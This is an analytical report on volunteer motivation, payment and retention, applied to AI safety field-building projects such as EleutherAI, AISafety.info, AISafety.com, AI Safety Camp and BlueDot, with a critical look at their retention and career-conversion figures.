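Psychologists have studied retention by asking people why they volunteer. *Understanding and Assessing the Motivations of Volunteers* (Clary, Snyder and colleagues, 1998) presents a questionnaire that measures six motives: acting on one's values, learning, social ties, career benefits, relief from guilt or personal troubles, and feeling better about oneself. The paper's theory predicts that volunteers will be satisfied and want to continue when the work fulfils their motives. For example, someone who wants career experience may soon tire of a task that suits someone who wants company.

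Matching tasks to volunteers' motives is different from matching tasks to their skills. A programmer might volunteer to get better at programming or to have a break from it, and organisers can find out which only by asking. In studies by Clary and colleagues, hospital volunteers whose work met their main motives were more satisfied, and students whose volunteering did so were keener to volunteer in future. These results don't show that either group stayed longer.

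Omoto and Snyder's *Sustained Helping Without Obligation* (1995) did measure how long people stayed, following 116 people who volunteered to help people with AIDS. Those with stronger motives served longer, and the motives that mattered included what volunteers hoped to gain for themselves, such as understanding or self-esteem. Volunteers with a generally helpful disposition were more satisfied but did not serve longer. Those with less social support also stayed longer, perhaps because the work gave them company. Friends and family may also have discouraged some of the others, because AIDS carried a heavy stigma at the time. The study was small and covered one demanding kind of work, so the details may not apply elsewhere, but it is a good reason not to assume that the most selfless applicants will stay longest.

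What people want can also change while they volunteer. *The Volunteer Stages and Transitions Model* (Haski-Leventhal and Bargal, 2008) describes five stages among volunteers at an Israeli organisation for young people at risk: nominee, newcomer, emotional involvement, established volunteer and retiring. A newcomer needs to learn the job and get to know people, while an established volunteer may be tired or bored and need a different role. Because the model comes from close study of one organisation, it is more useful as a list of things to look out for than as a timetable. Eisner and colleagues give an example from the March of Dimes, a charity for mothers and babies. Someone who has joined its fundraising walk two years running may be about to drop out, so the charity might ask that person to speak to expectant mothers and later to manage a local event.

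Much of the research on why volunteers leave measures only whether they intend to. *Predictors of Turnover Amongst Volunteers* (Forner, Holtrop and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of such studies, found that satisfied and committed volunteers were less likely to intend to leave. In Britain, NCVO found that 81% of satisfied volunteers said they were likely to continue, compared with 26% of dissatisfied ones.

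Volunteers don't always act on their intentions to stay or leave. A happy volunteer may get a job in another city, and an unhappy one may stay because nobody else will do the work. Surveys also make the link between satisfaction and intentions look stronger than it is, because the same person answers both questions in the same mood. End-of-course surveys that ask whether participants plan to work in AI safety have the same weaknesses. An organiser can improve on them with little effort by keeping the answers and checking a year later what each person is doing.

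### Small payments

Some organisations offer volunteers a little money to encourage them to do more. In *Does Pay Motivate Volunteers?*, Frey and Goette (1999) used Swiss survey data to test whether payment could instead reduce the hours people volunteer. Among volunteers who received money, those paid more worked more hours. But receiving any payment at all was associated with fewer hours, and at the median payment volunteers worked less than they would have unpaid. The usual explanation is that payment makes people see the work as a badly paid job rather than a favour.

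Invented numbers can illustrate how the two effects combine. Suppose that being paid at all reduces a volunteer's time by four hours a month, and that every $25 adds one hour. A volunteer who gets $50 a month then works two hours less than an unpaid one, one who gets $100 works the same, and one who gets $200 works four hours more.

Frey and Goette's data, like the survey of charities, are limited because the work organisations pay for may differ from the work people do for free. Experiments avoid this problem. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini sent Israeli students to collect donations for charity. Students promised 1% of what they raised collected less than students promised nothing. Those promised 10% collected more than the 1% group, but no more than the unpaid students.

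Other studies found that small rewards work. Carpenter and Myers (2010), in *Why Volunteer?*, studied volunteer firefighters in Vermont, some of whom received small stipends. The stipends encouraged volunteering, but had less effect on people who cared more about their reputation. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2014), in *Rewarding Volunteers*, ran a field experiment in which the American Red Cross offered people $5, $10 or $15 gift cards to give blood. The cards made people more likely to donate, and larger ones had a greater effect. Some of the extra donors would otherwise have given blood at another place or time, and the cards neither raised nor lowered donations in the long term.

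Giving blood takes about an hour, and people may feel differently about a token payment for months of work. None of these studies directly tested whether payment keeps volunteers from one year to the next. For a volunteer project with a small budget, covering volunteers' expenses is probably the safest use of the money, because it removes a cost without putting a low price on their time.

A stipend large enough to live on lets people take part who couldn't otherwise afford to. Eisner and colleagues recommend programmes such as Experience Corps, which pay a modest stipend for sustained service so that people with different incomes can join. The findings on token payments are therefore a poor argument against paid fellowships such as MATS, because few people could give up a job to join one without a stipend.

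## EleutherAI and AISafety.info: projects built by volunteers

Some volunteer projects in AI safety teach skills that companies pay a lot for. EleutherAI, a group that began on a chat server in 2020, trained some of the first large language models that anyone could download, then lost many of its leaders to paid jobs. AISafety.info and AISafety.com, two websites that help people enter the field, have had more trouble paying anyone. Nearly all the evidence about these projects comes from the people who ran them.

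### How volunteers trained a language model

In 2020, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a large language model, which is a system that learns to produce text by predicting what comes next in a huge amount of text. OpenAI kept the model private. That July, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a server on Discord, a chat service, for people who wanted to build a version that anyone could use and study. Many of them hoped outside researchers would use it to look for dangers, though other people in AI safety think releasing powerful models makes things worse.

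EleutherAI's founders didn't expect to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had little else to do, according to the group's history of its first year (EleutherAI, 2021). Volunteers spent months assembling the Pile, a large collection of text for training models, and published it on New Year's Day 2021. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, then offered to supply chips in exchange for public thanks, a smaller version of the model and a promise to release it, with no money involved. After several smaller models, the group released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. With 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), it was then the largest language model that anyone could freely download.

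Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) report in *EleutherAI* that anyone could enter the server, read almost every discussion and start helping. Someone with an idea usually ran the first experiments alone, recruited volunteers once it looked promising, and then asked for a share of the group's computing power. Newcomers could search old conversations to learn how a project worked, which removed some of the barriers that Steinmacher and colleagues found in open source. The paper mentions people with little background in computer science who were leading projects or doing core work within weeks.

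Members told similar stories in the 2021 history. A bored web developer who arrived from a Reddit post spent the next month collecting and processing data. An undergraduate who thought it couldn't hurt to stick around went on to help develop the training software, write papers and maintain the website. These accounts come from people who stayed, and nobody counted those who visited and left.

EleutherAI's volunteer retention rate would have been difficult to calculate because it had no formal membership to use as a starting group, and people could leave without telling anyone. Phang and colleagues report that some volunteers started out keen but then gradually did less, delivered work very late or never delivered it.

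### Why EleutherAI stalled in 2022

After the release of GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI went through a lull from about April to July 2022, and activity fell so far that members sometimes wondered whether the group was over. In its second retrospective, EleutherAI gives two main reasons: former leaders had left for other employers, and the active members who remained were mostly working on projects organised elsewhere. Leahy and Black had founded Conjecture, an alignment company, and Gao and another member, Ben Wang, had joined OpenAI. Stability AI, a company that makes image generators, had hired most of the people with experience of generating images from text.

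High pay elsewhere was one reason volunteers left. Few people in 2022 had experience of training a large model, and EleutherAI's volunteers gained it on the group's projects. Stella Biderman, who later led the group's reorganisation, concluded that it was extremely difficult to keep people while teaching them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and asking them to use those skills for free. American charities that trained their volunteers kept slightly more of them than those that didn't, according to Hager and Brudney's survey, but those charities were rarely training people for such well-paid jobs.

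Leahy stressed a different problem, that people won't do boring work unless someone pays them. After starting to train the 20-billion-parameter model, for example, the volunteers realised they didn't have enough storage for all the saved copies they wanted to keep. They decided to leave the run alone and move old copies elsewhere by hand from time to time. More than once they forgot, and the run crashed. The group could also be slow to write papers. It built a popular tool for generating images in spring 2021 but didn't write it up until the following year.

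Volunteers did, however, spend months on very dull work to assemble the Pile. When the group announced GPT-NeoX-20B, it promised to release the model and a technical report a week later, partly to motivate itself, and members finished a draft of the report in time. People seem willing to do boring work without pay when the goal is exciting and the end is in sight. It is harder to get volunteers to do chores that go on indefinitely, such as moving files or answering the same questions.

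The departures then made the server less attractive to everyone else. Many people had come to be near researchers doing advanced work, even if they never joined a project. With fewer projects to watch or join, members took their own work to more active places, which reduced activity on the server further, in what EleutherAI calls a "vicious cycle".

In a made-up example, six leaders each run a project with five volunteers. If three leaders take jobs and everyone else stays, the group loses three of its 36 people. If their projects then stop and the 15 volunteers on them leave too, it loses 18, or half. In a survey, the 15 might well blame a lack of time or interest, and their answers wouldn't show that the losses began when three leaders took jobs.

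Leahy and Biderman both had paid organisations to build, which gave them a reason to emphasise the limits of volunteering. Other changes may also have reduced volunteering. The pandemic was keeping fewer people at home, and the group had just finished a model it had worked towards for more than a year. By the end of 2022 several larger models were publicly available, so there was less need for volunteers to train another. But the explanation that people left for jobs has the most direct support, because the retrospective names who left and where they went.

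EleutherAI's members kept doing research through the lull. EleutherAI counted 28 papers by its members over about 18 months that included the lull, but it led very little of that work during the slow months. A group that counts everything its members publish can therefore look productive even while its own projects are running out of people.

### From volunteers to paid staff

Biderman had offers from companies too, but spent the summer of 2022 planning how to revive EleutherAI. She thought the most important step was to get people working on the server again, where others could see them. She opened a public channel for Pythia, a set of models built to study how a model changes during training, and persuaded two other researchers to run projects on the server. She also helped current and former contributors find funding to work on EleutherAI part-time. Stability AI, which had hired some of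 EleutherAI's members, supported the revival.

Activity recovered over the following months, and nearly a dozen people were working on interpretability papers. The Tuned Lens, a method for examining a language model's internal processing, was one of the revived projects. It had stalled after one of its developers started a company and the others got busy. Nora Belrose, who had joined after a friend told her about the research on the server, picked it up and developed it into several new projects. Outsiders also revived many of the abandoned open source projects that Avelino and colleagues studied. But Biderman restarted visible projects and found money for contributors at about the same time, so it's impossible to tell which helped more.

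In early 2023 EleutherAI became a nonprofit research institute. It explained that most contributors couldn't keep doing advanced research on top of a 40-hour week, and that more than 20 of its regular contributors were now doing research full-time. Leahy and Black formally stepped down as leaders, though Leahy joined the board.

Salaries gave people time for the work but could not match what companies paid. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had hired away EleutherAI staff, whose pay then tripled or quadrupled. The institute's yearly budget was under $3 million, which is less than $200,000 each if split among 15 people, even if EleutherAI spent it on nothing else. Biderman had turned down a venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million if the institute gave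 up its nonprofit status.

In 2026 EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with "a dozen or so regular volunteers and external collaborators". The Chronicle of Philanthropy's article mentions hundreds of volunteer researchers. The larger number may include everyone who helps occasionally. If so, only a small share of the volunteers can be relied on. A funder comparing volunteer projects should ask how many volunteers contributed in, say, each of the last three months.

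EleutherAI now asks people who want to learn about AI research to mainly observe on its server. In 2022, Phang and colleagues had described easy entry for beginners as one of the main benefits of working in public. EleutherAI has 15 staff, so it makes sense to limit how many beginners' questions its researchers handle, but newcomers then need another way to start.

Whether the departures were a loss to AI safety depends on what people left to do. Leahy, Black and Gao moved to paid work on alignment, so they stayed in the field. The people who went to Stability AI to work on image generation mostly took their skills outside AI safety. Another member, Shivanshu Purohit, wrote in 2021 that EleutherAI had led him to focus on AI safety for the first time and that friends he made there had helped him find his first stable job. Two years later he was one of the three people running the new institute.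 Finding out how common such careers are would require tracing the hundreds of people who contributed over the years, many of them under pseudonyms.

### A summer programme with no budget

People with no research experience kept offering to help EleutherAI, but there was no organised way for them to start. A conversation in the server's off-topic channel led to a programme for them, the *Summer of Open Science*. In July 2025 EleutherAI invited newcomers to spend August on a project with an experienced researcher as their mentor. The programme is now called the Summer of Open AI Research, or SOAR.

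EleutherAI's organisers had no budget and expected about 100 applications. In a retrospective published in May 2026, EleutherAI reports receiving more than 500 in two weeks and accepting 142 people for 12 projects. Two projects stopped after the first week, and 99 participants were still active at the end, a retention rate of just under 70%.

This rate covers everyone the organisers accepted, but it may depend more on whether projects survived than on whether participants chose to stay. The projects averaged about 12 participants each, so the two that stopped probably had around 24 in total. If none of those people moved to another project, the other ten projects kept 99 of about 118 participants, or 84%. In that case, more than half of the 43 losses came from the two projects that stopped. Organisers could prevent some of those losses by finding a second mentor for each project or keeping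 places open in other projects.

A month is too short to show much about careers. Students can fit it into their summer holiday, and people with jobs can put up with busy evenings for a few weeks. Few will face the things that usually end a longer commitment, such as a new job, a move or running out of money. Finishing a project also doesn't mean that anyone will offer them a research post. The dropout rate in the first month is a poor guide to later months, because losses are usually heaviest at the start.

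Some participants did keep working for months after the programme, and their projects led to at least four papers accepted at conference workshops, with more under submission. Others produced a Python package and a website. The four papers have 27 authors. Even if all 27 were participants rather than mentors, they would make up only 19% of the people accepted to the programme. For most of the participants involved, the paper was their first publication, which could help them in later applications.

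Only one of the four papers, on a way to reduce false statements by language models, is close to AI safety. The others cover piano music, audio compression and how models interpret spatial relations in images. This mix fits SOAR's focus on open AI research in general, but it means someone could do very well in the programme without ever working on safety.

EleutherAI says participants who finished SOAR were satisfied, and that the programme helped people get into other fellowships, find jobs or do better in the jobs they had. One became a MATS fellow and thought SOAR had made him look like a serious AI researcher rather than a physicist following a trend. His case shows how a short programme can help someone get a place on a longer one. The 43 people who dropped out would probably have been less positive about SOAR.

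EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* describes a five-week programme for 2026, with projects that require six to 30 hours a week. Several projects had places for only one or two participants, far fewer than the previous year's average. The organisers expected a lower retention rate than in 2025. They should report retention separately for projects with low and high weekly hours, since staying active for six hours a week is much easier than for 30.

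The first SOAR ended more than a year ago. The organisers presumably still have the names of all 142 people they accepted, and could look up what each is doing now. A few days of searching would produce a conversion rate that includes the dropouts.

### AISafety.info pays for writing

AISafety.info answers common questions about the risks of advanced AI. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos on the subject, started the project, and volunteers built the site. By early 2023 the main software worked, but many answers still needed writing or improving.

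In February 2023, the organisers' announcement *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* offered up to five people $2,500 a month to do some of this work, writing and editing full-time for three months. That is about $14 an hour for a 40-hour week, well above the token payments that seem to put some volunteers off, but low for anyone who could get a job in software. The organisers also hoped that explaining other people's research would be a good way for aspiring researchers to learn.

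To apply, people wrote or improved answers as volunteers, gave one another feedback, and then submitted a form listing their contributions. The organisers looked for good writing, useful feedback and help with bringing in other applicants. This process tests applicants on the actual job and gives them a reason to help newcomers, which volunteers often have little time to do. It also favours people who can take on several weeks of unpaid work, and the site keeps the contributions of those who don't get a place.

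A second fellowship ran from July to October 2023. The organisers chose fellows mainly from a three-day writing event in June, which was a much smaller commitment for applicants than the first round. The site had 280 published answers and hundreds of drafts at its soft launch in October. Paying a few people for fixed periods seems to have got a lot written, though nobody knows how much volunteers would have written without the fellowships.

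Funders were more willing to pay for writers than for developers. According to Manifund's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, two funders had given the project about $46,000 and $54,000 for writing fellowships. A third had offered $75,000 for another round but had not accepted a larger request to pay the development team. At the October launch, the organisers were still looking for a volunteer to lead a redesign of the site.

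Unlike software maintenance, a fellowship has a fixed cost, an end date and results that are easy to show to a donor. But after the fellows leave, a site with hundreds of articles still needs someone to keep the search working and the text up to date, and text about AI goes out of date quickly. A funder who pays for a writing fellowship could set aside part of the grant for a year of maintenance.

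The fellowships don't seem to have become a permanent route into the field. Longterm Wiki lists them as paused and mentions an emergency appeal for $40,000 in 2024, but it is a weak source because it is largely machine-written. In March 2026 AISafety.info was asking volunteers to suggest improvements to its articles, which takes only minutes. No published figures show how many former fellows still work in AI safety.

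### AISafety.com and the search for one salary

Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED) is a nonprofit and volunteer community that builds and supports online fieldbuilding projects. Its members have made a map of AI safety organisations, a list of training programmes and several other directories.

In 2023 the group asked for a year's funding so that three people could work full-time. Manifund's *12 months funding for 3 people to work full-time on projects* says AED had received no funding and had relied entirely on volunteers. But two people connected with the application had received free accommodation and meals for months from CEEALAR, a charity that houses people working on global problems, and one of them was also a paid AISafety.info fellow. People can volunteer full-time only if they have savings or someone else pays for their food and rent, so a project with no budget may depend on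 another organisation's money.

Relying on volunteers also left Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED) with unfinished work. At Ryan Kidd's request, its volunteers built a careers site for people entering the field, but AED said it had not launched the site because it needed someone to handle the content. People at EleutherAI had similarly tended to put off maintenance and writing. Both projects lacked someone with continuing responsibility for work that others found less interesting.

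Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED) tried again with a fundraiser in 2024, so that some of its volunteers could work full-time. Its campaign page shows $13,965 raised, just short of the next milestone of $15,000. At the AISafety.info fellowship rate, the amount raised would pay one person for five and a half months. Few people would leave a secure job for that, particularly if they had to start raising money for the next six months almost immediately.

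AISafety.com, a hub for the field's courses, jobs, events and other resources, now has a small but steadier income. A 2026 draft of its *About us* page lists a budget of about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This covers one full-time and one quarter-time salary, plus costs such as hosting. More than 30 volunteers help with programming, design or user testing, usually on one project at a time.

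This arrangement allows for volunteers who come and go. Someone can redesign a page and leave without putting the rest of the site at risk, because a paid employee knows what still needs doing. The arrangement would work less well for training a large model, where a volunteer may need weeks to understand the software before becoming useful. It also leaves the site dependent on that employee. The site has only 1.25 paid posts, so one resignation would remove most of the paid staff, and a single funder's decision could remove all of it.

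### Projects looking for an owner

AISafety.com also keeps a list of projects that need help, called *Volunteer projects*. The 24 March 2026 version has 38 entries, each with a contact and a status. A copy from a month later has 34.

| Status | March 2026 | April 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 18 | 17 | AI Safety Quest, which helps newcomers find projects |
| Seeking owner | 16 | 14 | A platform to match PhD applicants with supervisors |
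| Paused | 4 | 3 | TRecursive, a set of interactive maps of research |
| Total | 38 | 34 | |

Of the 38 projects, 16 have this label, and all 16 descriptions propose something for a volunteer to create. None describes a working project that somebody has abandoned, so the label is almost no evidence that projects lost their leaders. Eleven of the 16 proposals came from two sources: seven from the Center for Existential Safety and four from Bryce Robertson, AISafety.com's project manager.

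Some projects that need a successor have labels other than "seeking owner", so anyone using that label to find projects in danger of ending would miss them. The Alignment Research Dataset, which collects writing on alignment for chatbots and other tools, is labelled "active" but needs a maintainer. Stampede, a chatbot framework, is also "active", though its developer wants someone to take over. TRecursive is "paused" because its founder no longer has enough time.

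The list poses a different problem for newcomers because its tasks vary enormously in size. In March, one proposal was for a searchable collection of quotations from notable people who support AI safety. Another was for a worldwide network of off-grid places to live and work that could withstand a global catastrophe. Neither entry included an estimate of how long the work would take. The collection might be a good first task for a student with a free weekend, while the network would need money, land and experienced staff. Open source newcomers also struggled when projects gave them a long list of tasks without saying how hard each one was.

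Four entries disappeared from the list between March and April, although the later copy still had the March date. One was AED's monthly call, already paused, where people could find a project or pitch their own to other volunteers. The others were a proposed ranking of memes about AI risk, a proposed travel fund for people in poorer countries, and a nonprofit that wanted help with social media. An entry may disappear because the project has closed, found enough volunteers or asked to come off the list. Anyone who used only the current list to measure how long volunteer projects last would miss many of the failures.

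AISafety.com could make the list more useful by separating ideas for new projects from jobs on existing ones. For each job, it could give the estimated hours, who will review the work and when someone last worked on the project. Jobs that keep an existing project running should come first. A volunteer who takes over the Alignment Research Dataset, for instance, gets working software that people already depend on, while one who picks any of the 16 proposals has to start an organisation or build a product alone.

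## AI Safety Camp and open courses: how many participants become researchers

Newcomers at AI Safety Camp join a project that someone else has planned and will lead, so they don't have to pick an idea from a list and build it alone. The first camp took place in 2018, and recent ones have run online. In 2024 an outside firm tried to estimate how many participants had become researchers because of the camp. BlueDot made a similar estimate for one of its courses, and the two results are much closer than they look from the headline figures.

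### A team, a plan and ten hours a week

AI Safety Camp's 11th edition ran from January to April 2026. People applied to particular projects rather than to the programme as a whole. The events listing *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, from Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker, shows 27 projects, from alignment research to campaigns for a pause in AI development. Everyone was expected to put in 10 hours a week, or about 130 hours in total, which people can fit around a job or a degree.

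Each team has a lead, who proposes the project, picks the team and does a share of the work. Leads don't need to be well known. For research projects, AI Safety Camp accepts as a lead anyone who is a year into a PhD or has finished an AI safety research programme, including an earlier camp. One organiser explained that MATS has to make the most of a few very busy mentors, while the camp looks for people who want help with their own project. That lets the camp offer far more places.

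Having less experienced leads may not matter much. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an evaluation the camp didn't commission, was based on conversations with participants in earlier editions. It found that mentors added surprisingly little unless they put in a lot of time, which most didn't.

The camp pays people little or nothing. When it can afford stipends, it gives team members $1,000 and leads $1,500 for the whole three months, and only if they say the money would help. A MATS fellow gets $5,000 a month to live on.

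### How Arb Research counted new researchers

Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research, a research consultancy, published an assessment of AI Safety Camp in January 2024. They wanted to know how many participants had become AI safety researchers and would not have done so without the camp.

A survey of participants from every camp got 24 replies, about 10% of the 249 people who had taken part. A separate search covered 101 participants from camps 4 to 6, whether or not they had answered the survey. Those three camps had all run online, and enough time had passed for participants to have published.

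| Test | People | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First publication on AI or AI safety came after the camp | 21 of 101 looked up | 20.8% |
| As above, and plausibly changed career towards AI safety | 8 of 101 looked up | 7.9% |
| Called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 who replied | 16.7% |
| As above, counting everyone who didn't reply as a "no" | 4 of 249 participants | 1.6% |

The first test excluded papers from the camp project itself and any follow-up to it. Crediting the camp with all 21 people is still optimistic, since many were heading for research anyway. Holton and Yagudin therefore removed 13 who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight.

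Another eight survey respondents said the camp had nudged them towards alignment research but that they were already going that way. The 16.7% is probably too high, because people with strong feelings about a programme are the most likely to answer a survey about it. The 1.6% is almost certainly too low, because the eight people found by looking participants up would be 3.2% of all 249 even if no other camp had changed anyone's career.

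Holton and Yagudin gave most weight to the 7.9% figure and settled on a range of 5–10%, with 70% confidence. That seems about right for a sample this small, since with eight successes among 101 people, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%.

Publications are only a crude measure of who became a researcher. Someone who went into policy, or to a company that doesn't publish, wouldn't be counted. Neither would someone whose career grew out of their camp project, if all their papers came from it. Excluding people with research experience also leaves out any machine learning researcher whom the camp persuaded to switch to safety. But some of the eight might have entered the field without the camp, because AI safety was growing quickly and there were more ways to join each year.

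The raw conversion rate was far higher, with 17 of the 24 survey respondents (71%) working on AI safety, at least as a side project. Holton had expected that virtually all participants would have ended up in the field without the camp, and was surprised by how many seemed to owe their position to it.

### The price of one more researcher

The organisers had proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year. Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year and divided the budget by the number of new researchers:

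cost per new researcher = yearly budget ÷ (participants × conversion rate)

| Yearly budget | If 5% convert | If 10% convert |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

Their headline range, $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, uses only the two middle results. This makes sense if a cheap camp turns 5% of participants into researchers and an expensive one 10%. The organisers did say that a version costing under $58,000 would be worse, but nobody has tested whether spending five times as much doubles the conversion rate. If spending doesn't affect the rate, a new researcher costs $6,000 to $12,000 on the small budget and $30,000 to $60,000 on the large one.

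The calculation also leaves out participants' time, which can be substantial even when a programme looks cheap to a donor. At these rates it takes 10 to 20 participants to produce one new researcher, which at 130 hours each is 1,300 to 2,600 hours. The other participants also learn something and produce some research, so their time isn't wasted.

Holton and Yagudin compared the camp with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual AI safety researchers. Grants for people building up their skills averaged $53,000 a year, so the camp looks cheaper even if every one of those grants produced a researcher. But the two aren't really alternatives, because a camp participant who decides to become a researcher may well need a grant like that next. Kidd also objected that you can't have a good independent researcher without first paying to produce one.

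Cost per researcher also doesn't measure how much research a donor gets. A reader asked how the camp compared with other programmes in quality-adjusted years of research. Arb first estimated 333 years per $1 million, assuming that each new researcher costs $30,000 and works for 10 years. The reader pointed out that the model he had in mind discounts future research by 20% a year, so that 10 years count as only about 4.5, and gives engineers a tenth of the weight of scientists. Arb then cut the figure to about 75, assuming that half the recruits become scientists and ignoring the rest. It added that new researchers take time to get started, and that a three-year delay would halve the figure again. Together these changes lower the estimate by almost 90%, though none of them comes from new information about the camp. How soon participants become useful matters a lot to someone who expects the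 next few years to be the most important.

### Who paid for the assessment, and what it left out

The camp's organisers paid Arb $10,000 for the evaluation. Both of Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp and had friends among its alumni. In the comments on the camp's January 2024 funding appeal, one critic doubted that people often manage to publish something very negative about whoever is paying them. The organisers agreed that this was a fair worry, but replied that they had asked for an honest evaluation, that Leech had deliberately stood back, and that Holton, who led the work, had no connection with the camp.

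A more specific problem with the survey is that Leech was one of the respondents who called the camp pivotal, and the assessment presents him as typical of the researchers the camp produced. Without him, the rate is three out of 23, or 13%. The assessment also gives the number of such respondents as five in one place and four in another. The 7.9% figure doesn't depend on the survey, which is another reason to prefer it.

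Another reader argued that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to be assessed together. Holton and Yagudin shared this concern, and said they therefore trusted the figures for camps 4 to 6 most. Early camps met in person and attracted people who were already serious about a very obscure subject. One former participant recalled that the 2018 camp admitted about 80% of applicants, and thought the encouragement he got there would work 20 times better in person than online.

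This answers the objection for past camps, but the camp introduced its current system of project leads only after camp 6, so the 5–10% figure describes a format it no longer uses. The current rate could be higher or lower.

Holton and Yagudin did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research. A critic of the funding appeal thought this was a serious gap, because a few researchers produce most of the value and counting participants gives them all equal weight. He also noticed that only two of the papers the camp listed dated from 2022 or later. An organiser replied that the list covered only work done at the camp, and that alumni had published much more since. The critic's point that a few people matter most could also favour the camp. One alumnus at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, thought he might never have entered the field without the camp, and said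 that about four of the six people on his team had attended one. If one participant in a hundred turns out like him, that may matter more than whether the conversion rate is 5% or 10%.

It is hardest to tell whether participants would have become researchers anyway. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* notes that the camp selects people who are already getting more involved in AI safety. Holton and Yagudin list the same weakness themselves. They judged each person's history individually, without a comparison group such as applicants who narrowly missed a place.

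### Nearly the last camp

By the time the assessment came out, the camp had almost run out of money. Some of its earlier grants had come from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and the organisers had frozen $255,000 in case they had to give it back. One of the three staff left. The other two ran the ninth camp unpaid and announced in January 2024 that they had "no personal runway left to do this again". They had about $12,000 in donations and would have to return more than half of it unless they raised another $21,000.

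Someone who assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund explained in the comments why he had recommended against a grant. He was happy with the fund's grants to earlier camps, but in the new plans he found almost all the projects and their leads unexciting. He had considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few of them. Arb's evidence couldn't have changed his mind, because he already accepted that the earlier camps had worked.

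One organiser defended filtering projects lightly. She required each lead to have a plausible account of how the project might reduce risk, and otherwise let participants decide what was worth their time, since the solution to alignment might be something nobody had thought of yet. The disagreement is partly about what the camp is for. The evaluator was right to judge the projects if donors are funding research. But if they're funding training, what participants do afterwards is a better test, because even a mediocre project can teach people how to do research and show them whether they like it. However, a newcomer who spends three months on a bad idea may also conclude that bad ideas are common in the field.

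AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* reports that the ninth camp had the most participants so far, 159, and the smallest staff. The fundraiser raised just enough to pay the same two people for one more edition.

In their next appeal, the organisers listed what they could do with different amounts of money. With $15,000, they would support 10 projects but not run a full camp. With $40,000, plus about $21,000 left over, they could pay two people $30,500 each and host 25 projects. They acknowledged that many other programmes now trained newcomers, and that the field was shorter of money for salaries and people to manage organisations than of newcomers. They still argued for continuing, because demand for new people might rise again and restarting a camp after its staff had left would cost more than keeping it going.

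One of AI Safety Camp's two organisers from 2024 has gone back to research. For the 11th edition, one of her successors assessed 31 research proposals and accepted 19, while the other organiser took on 10 projects aimed at stopping or pausing AI development. In 2026 the camp still raises money one edition at a time. A donation page shows $20,000 raised of a $110,000 goal, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund promising to match every dollar. In early 2026 the camp was seeking $126,000 for the basic costs of a 12th edition, and up to $180,000 to plan further ahead and hire a third organiser. Its finances are much healthier than in 2024, but a programme that has to raise money for salaries every year can easily lose the people who know how to run it.

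### Do 37% of BlueDot's 2022 participants work in the field?

BlueDot reports that 37% of the participants in its 2022 alignment course now work on AI safety, a figure that is often repeated. BlueDot gave the figure in the title of a post on the forum LessWrong, *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024). The title first described these people as "having an impact", but BlueDot changed it to "working on AI safety" after readers objected.

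According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, 450 people applied and 342 received an offer. BlueDot later searched for them online, surveyed them in January 2024, and found 123 who worked roughly full-time on AI safety. That is 36% of 342, so the published percentage is slightly off.

The denominator is everyone who was offered a place, whether or not they started or finished the course. BlueDot had no reliable attendance records for 2022. Counting everyone is usually stricter, but here it also counts as a success someone who never came to a session and found a safety job two years later.

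The 123 include 18 people who were already working in AI safety when BlueDot accepted them, so the net gain is 105, or about 31% of those offered a place. Of the 105, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. BlueDot thinks the course helped these 85 find good roles sooner, which may be true and valuable, but it isn't the same as bringing in people who would not otherwise have entered the field.

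The remaining 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot believes most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. The 20 are 5.8% of the 342 students, which is within the range Holton and Yagudin estimated for the camp. The course cost about £440 a student, or around £150,000 in total, which is about £7,500 for each of the 20.

The 20 and the 85 are less certain than the 123. ChatGPT came out ten months after these people applied and made many people take AI more seriously, so some of the 20 might have changed their plans anyway. Some of the 85 might have given up without the course, since many people who plan to change career never do. BlueDot was also judging its own course. Still, 20 out of 123 is 16%, so 80,000 Hours' assumption of a 10% boost looks reasonable.

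So 36% is a fair estimate of how many people from the 2022 course were in the field two years later, but it's a poor measure of the course's effect, because it doesn't show how many were there because of the course.

### Larger courses and newer claims

BlueDot has grown a lot since then, and its figures have become harder to interpret. According to a 2025 job advertisement for BlueDot Impact, it had trained about 5,000 people since 2022, and around 1,000 of them (20%) were in "high-impact jobs". More recent figures from 80,000 Hours put the share at 14%. The rate could fall without the courses getting worse, because many of the newer participants have had only months to find a job, and a course that takes thousands of people will include more who are just curious.

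The number of people trained isn't certain either. BlueDot Impact gives 400 participants for 2022 and 900 for 2023 in the history on its website, but in its report on 2023 it says that over 2,000 people had graduated since 2022.

In November 2026 BlueDot Impact claimed on its home page that 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. This figure is hard to check or compare with the 36%. It covers people who finished, not everyone offered a place. BlueDot doesn't explain how it measured the figure or what makes a role impactful, and readers had already complained in 2024 that the word wasn't explained. It's also unclear whether the figure includes people who already had such a job when the course began.

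Grants will soon make it even harder to tell how much courses help people become researchers. BlueDot has raised $71 million and awarded $12.6 million in grants, and it now offers people $20,000 to $200,000 to leave their job and move into the field. If someone takes a 25- to 40-hour course, wins a grant and becomes a researcher, the grant may well be the main reason, so BlueDot should report careers separately for people with and without grants.

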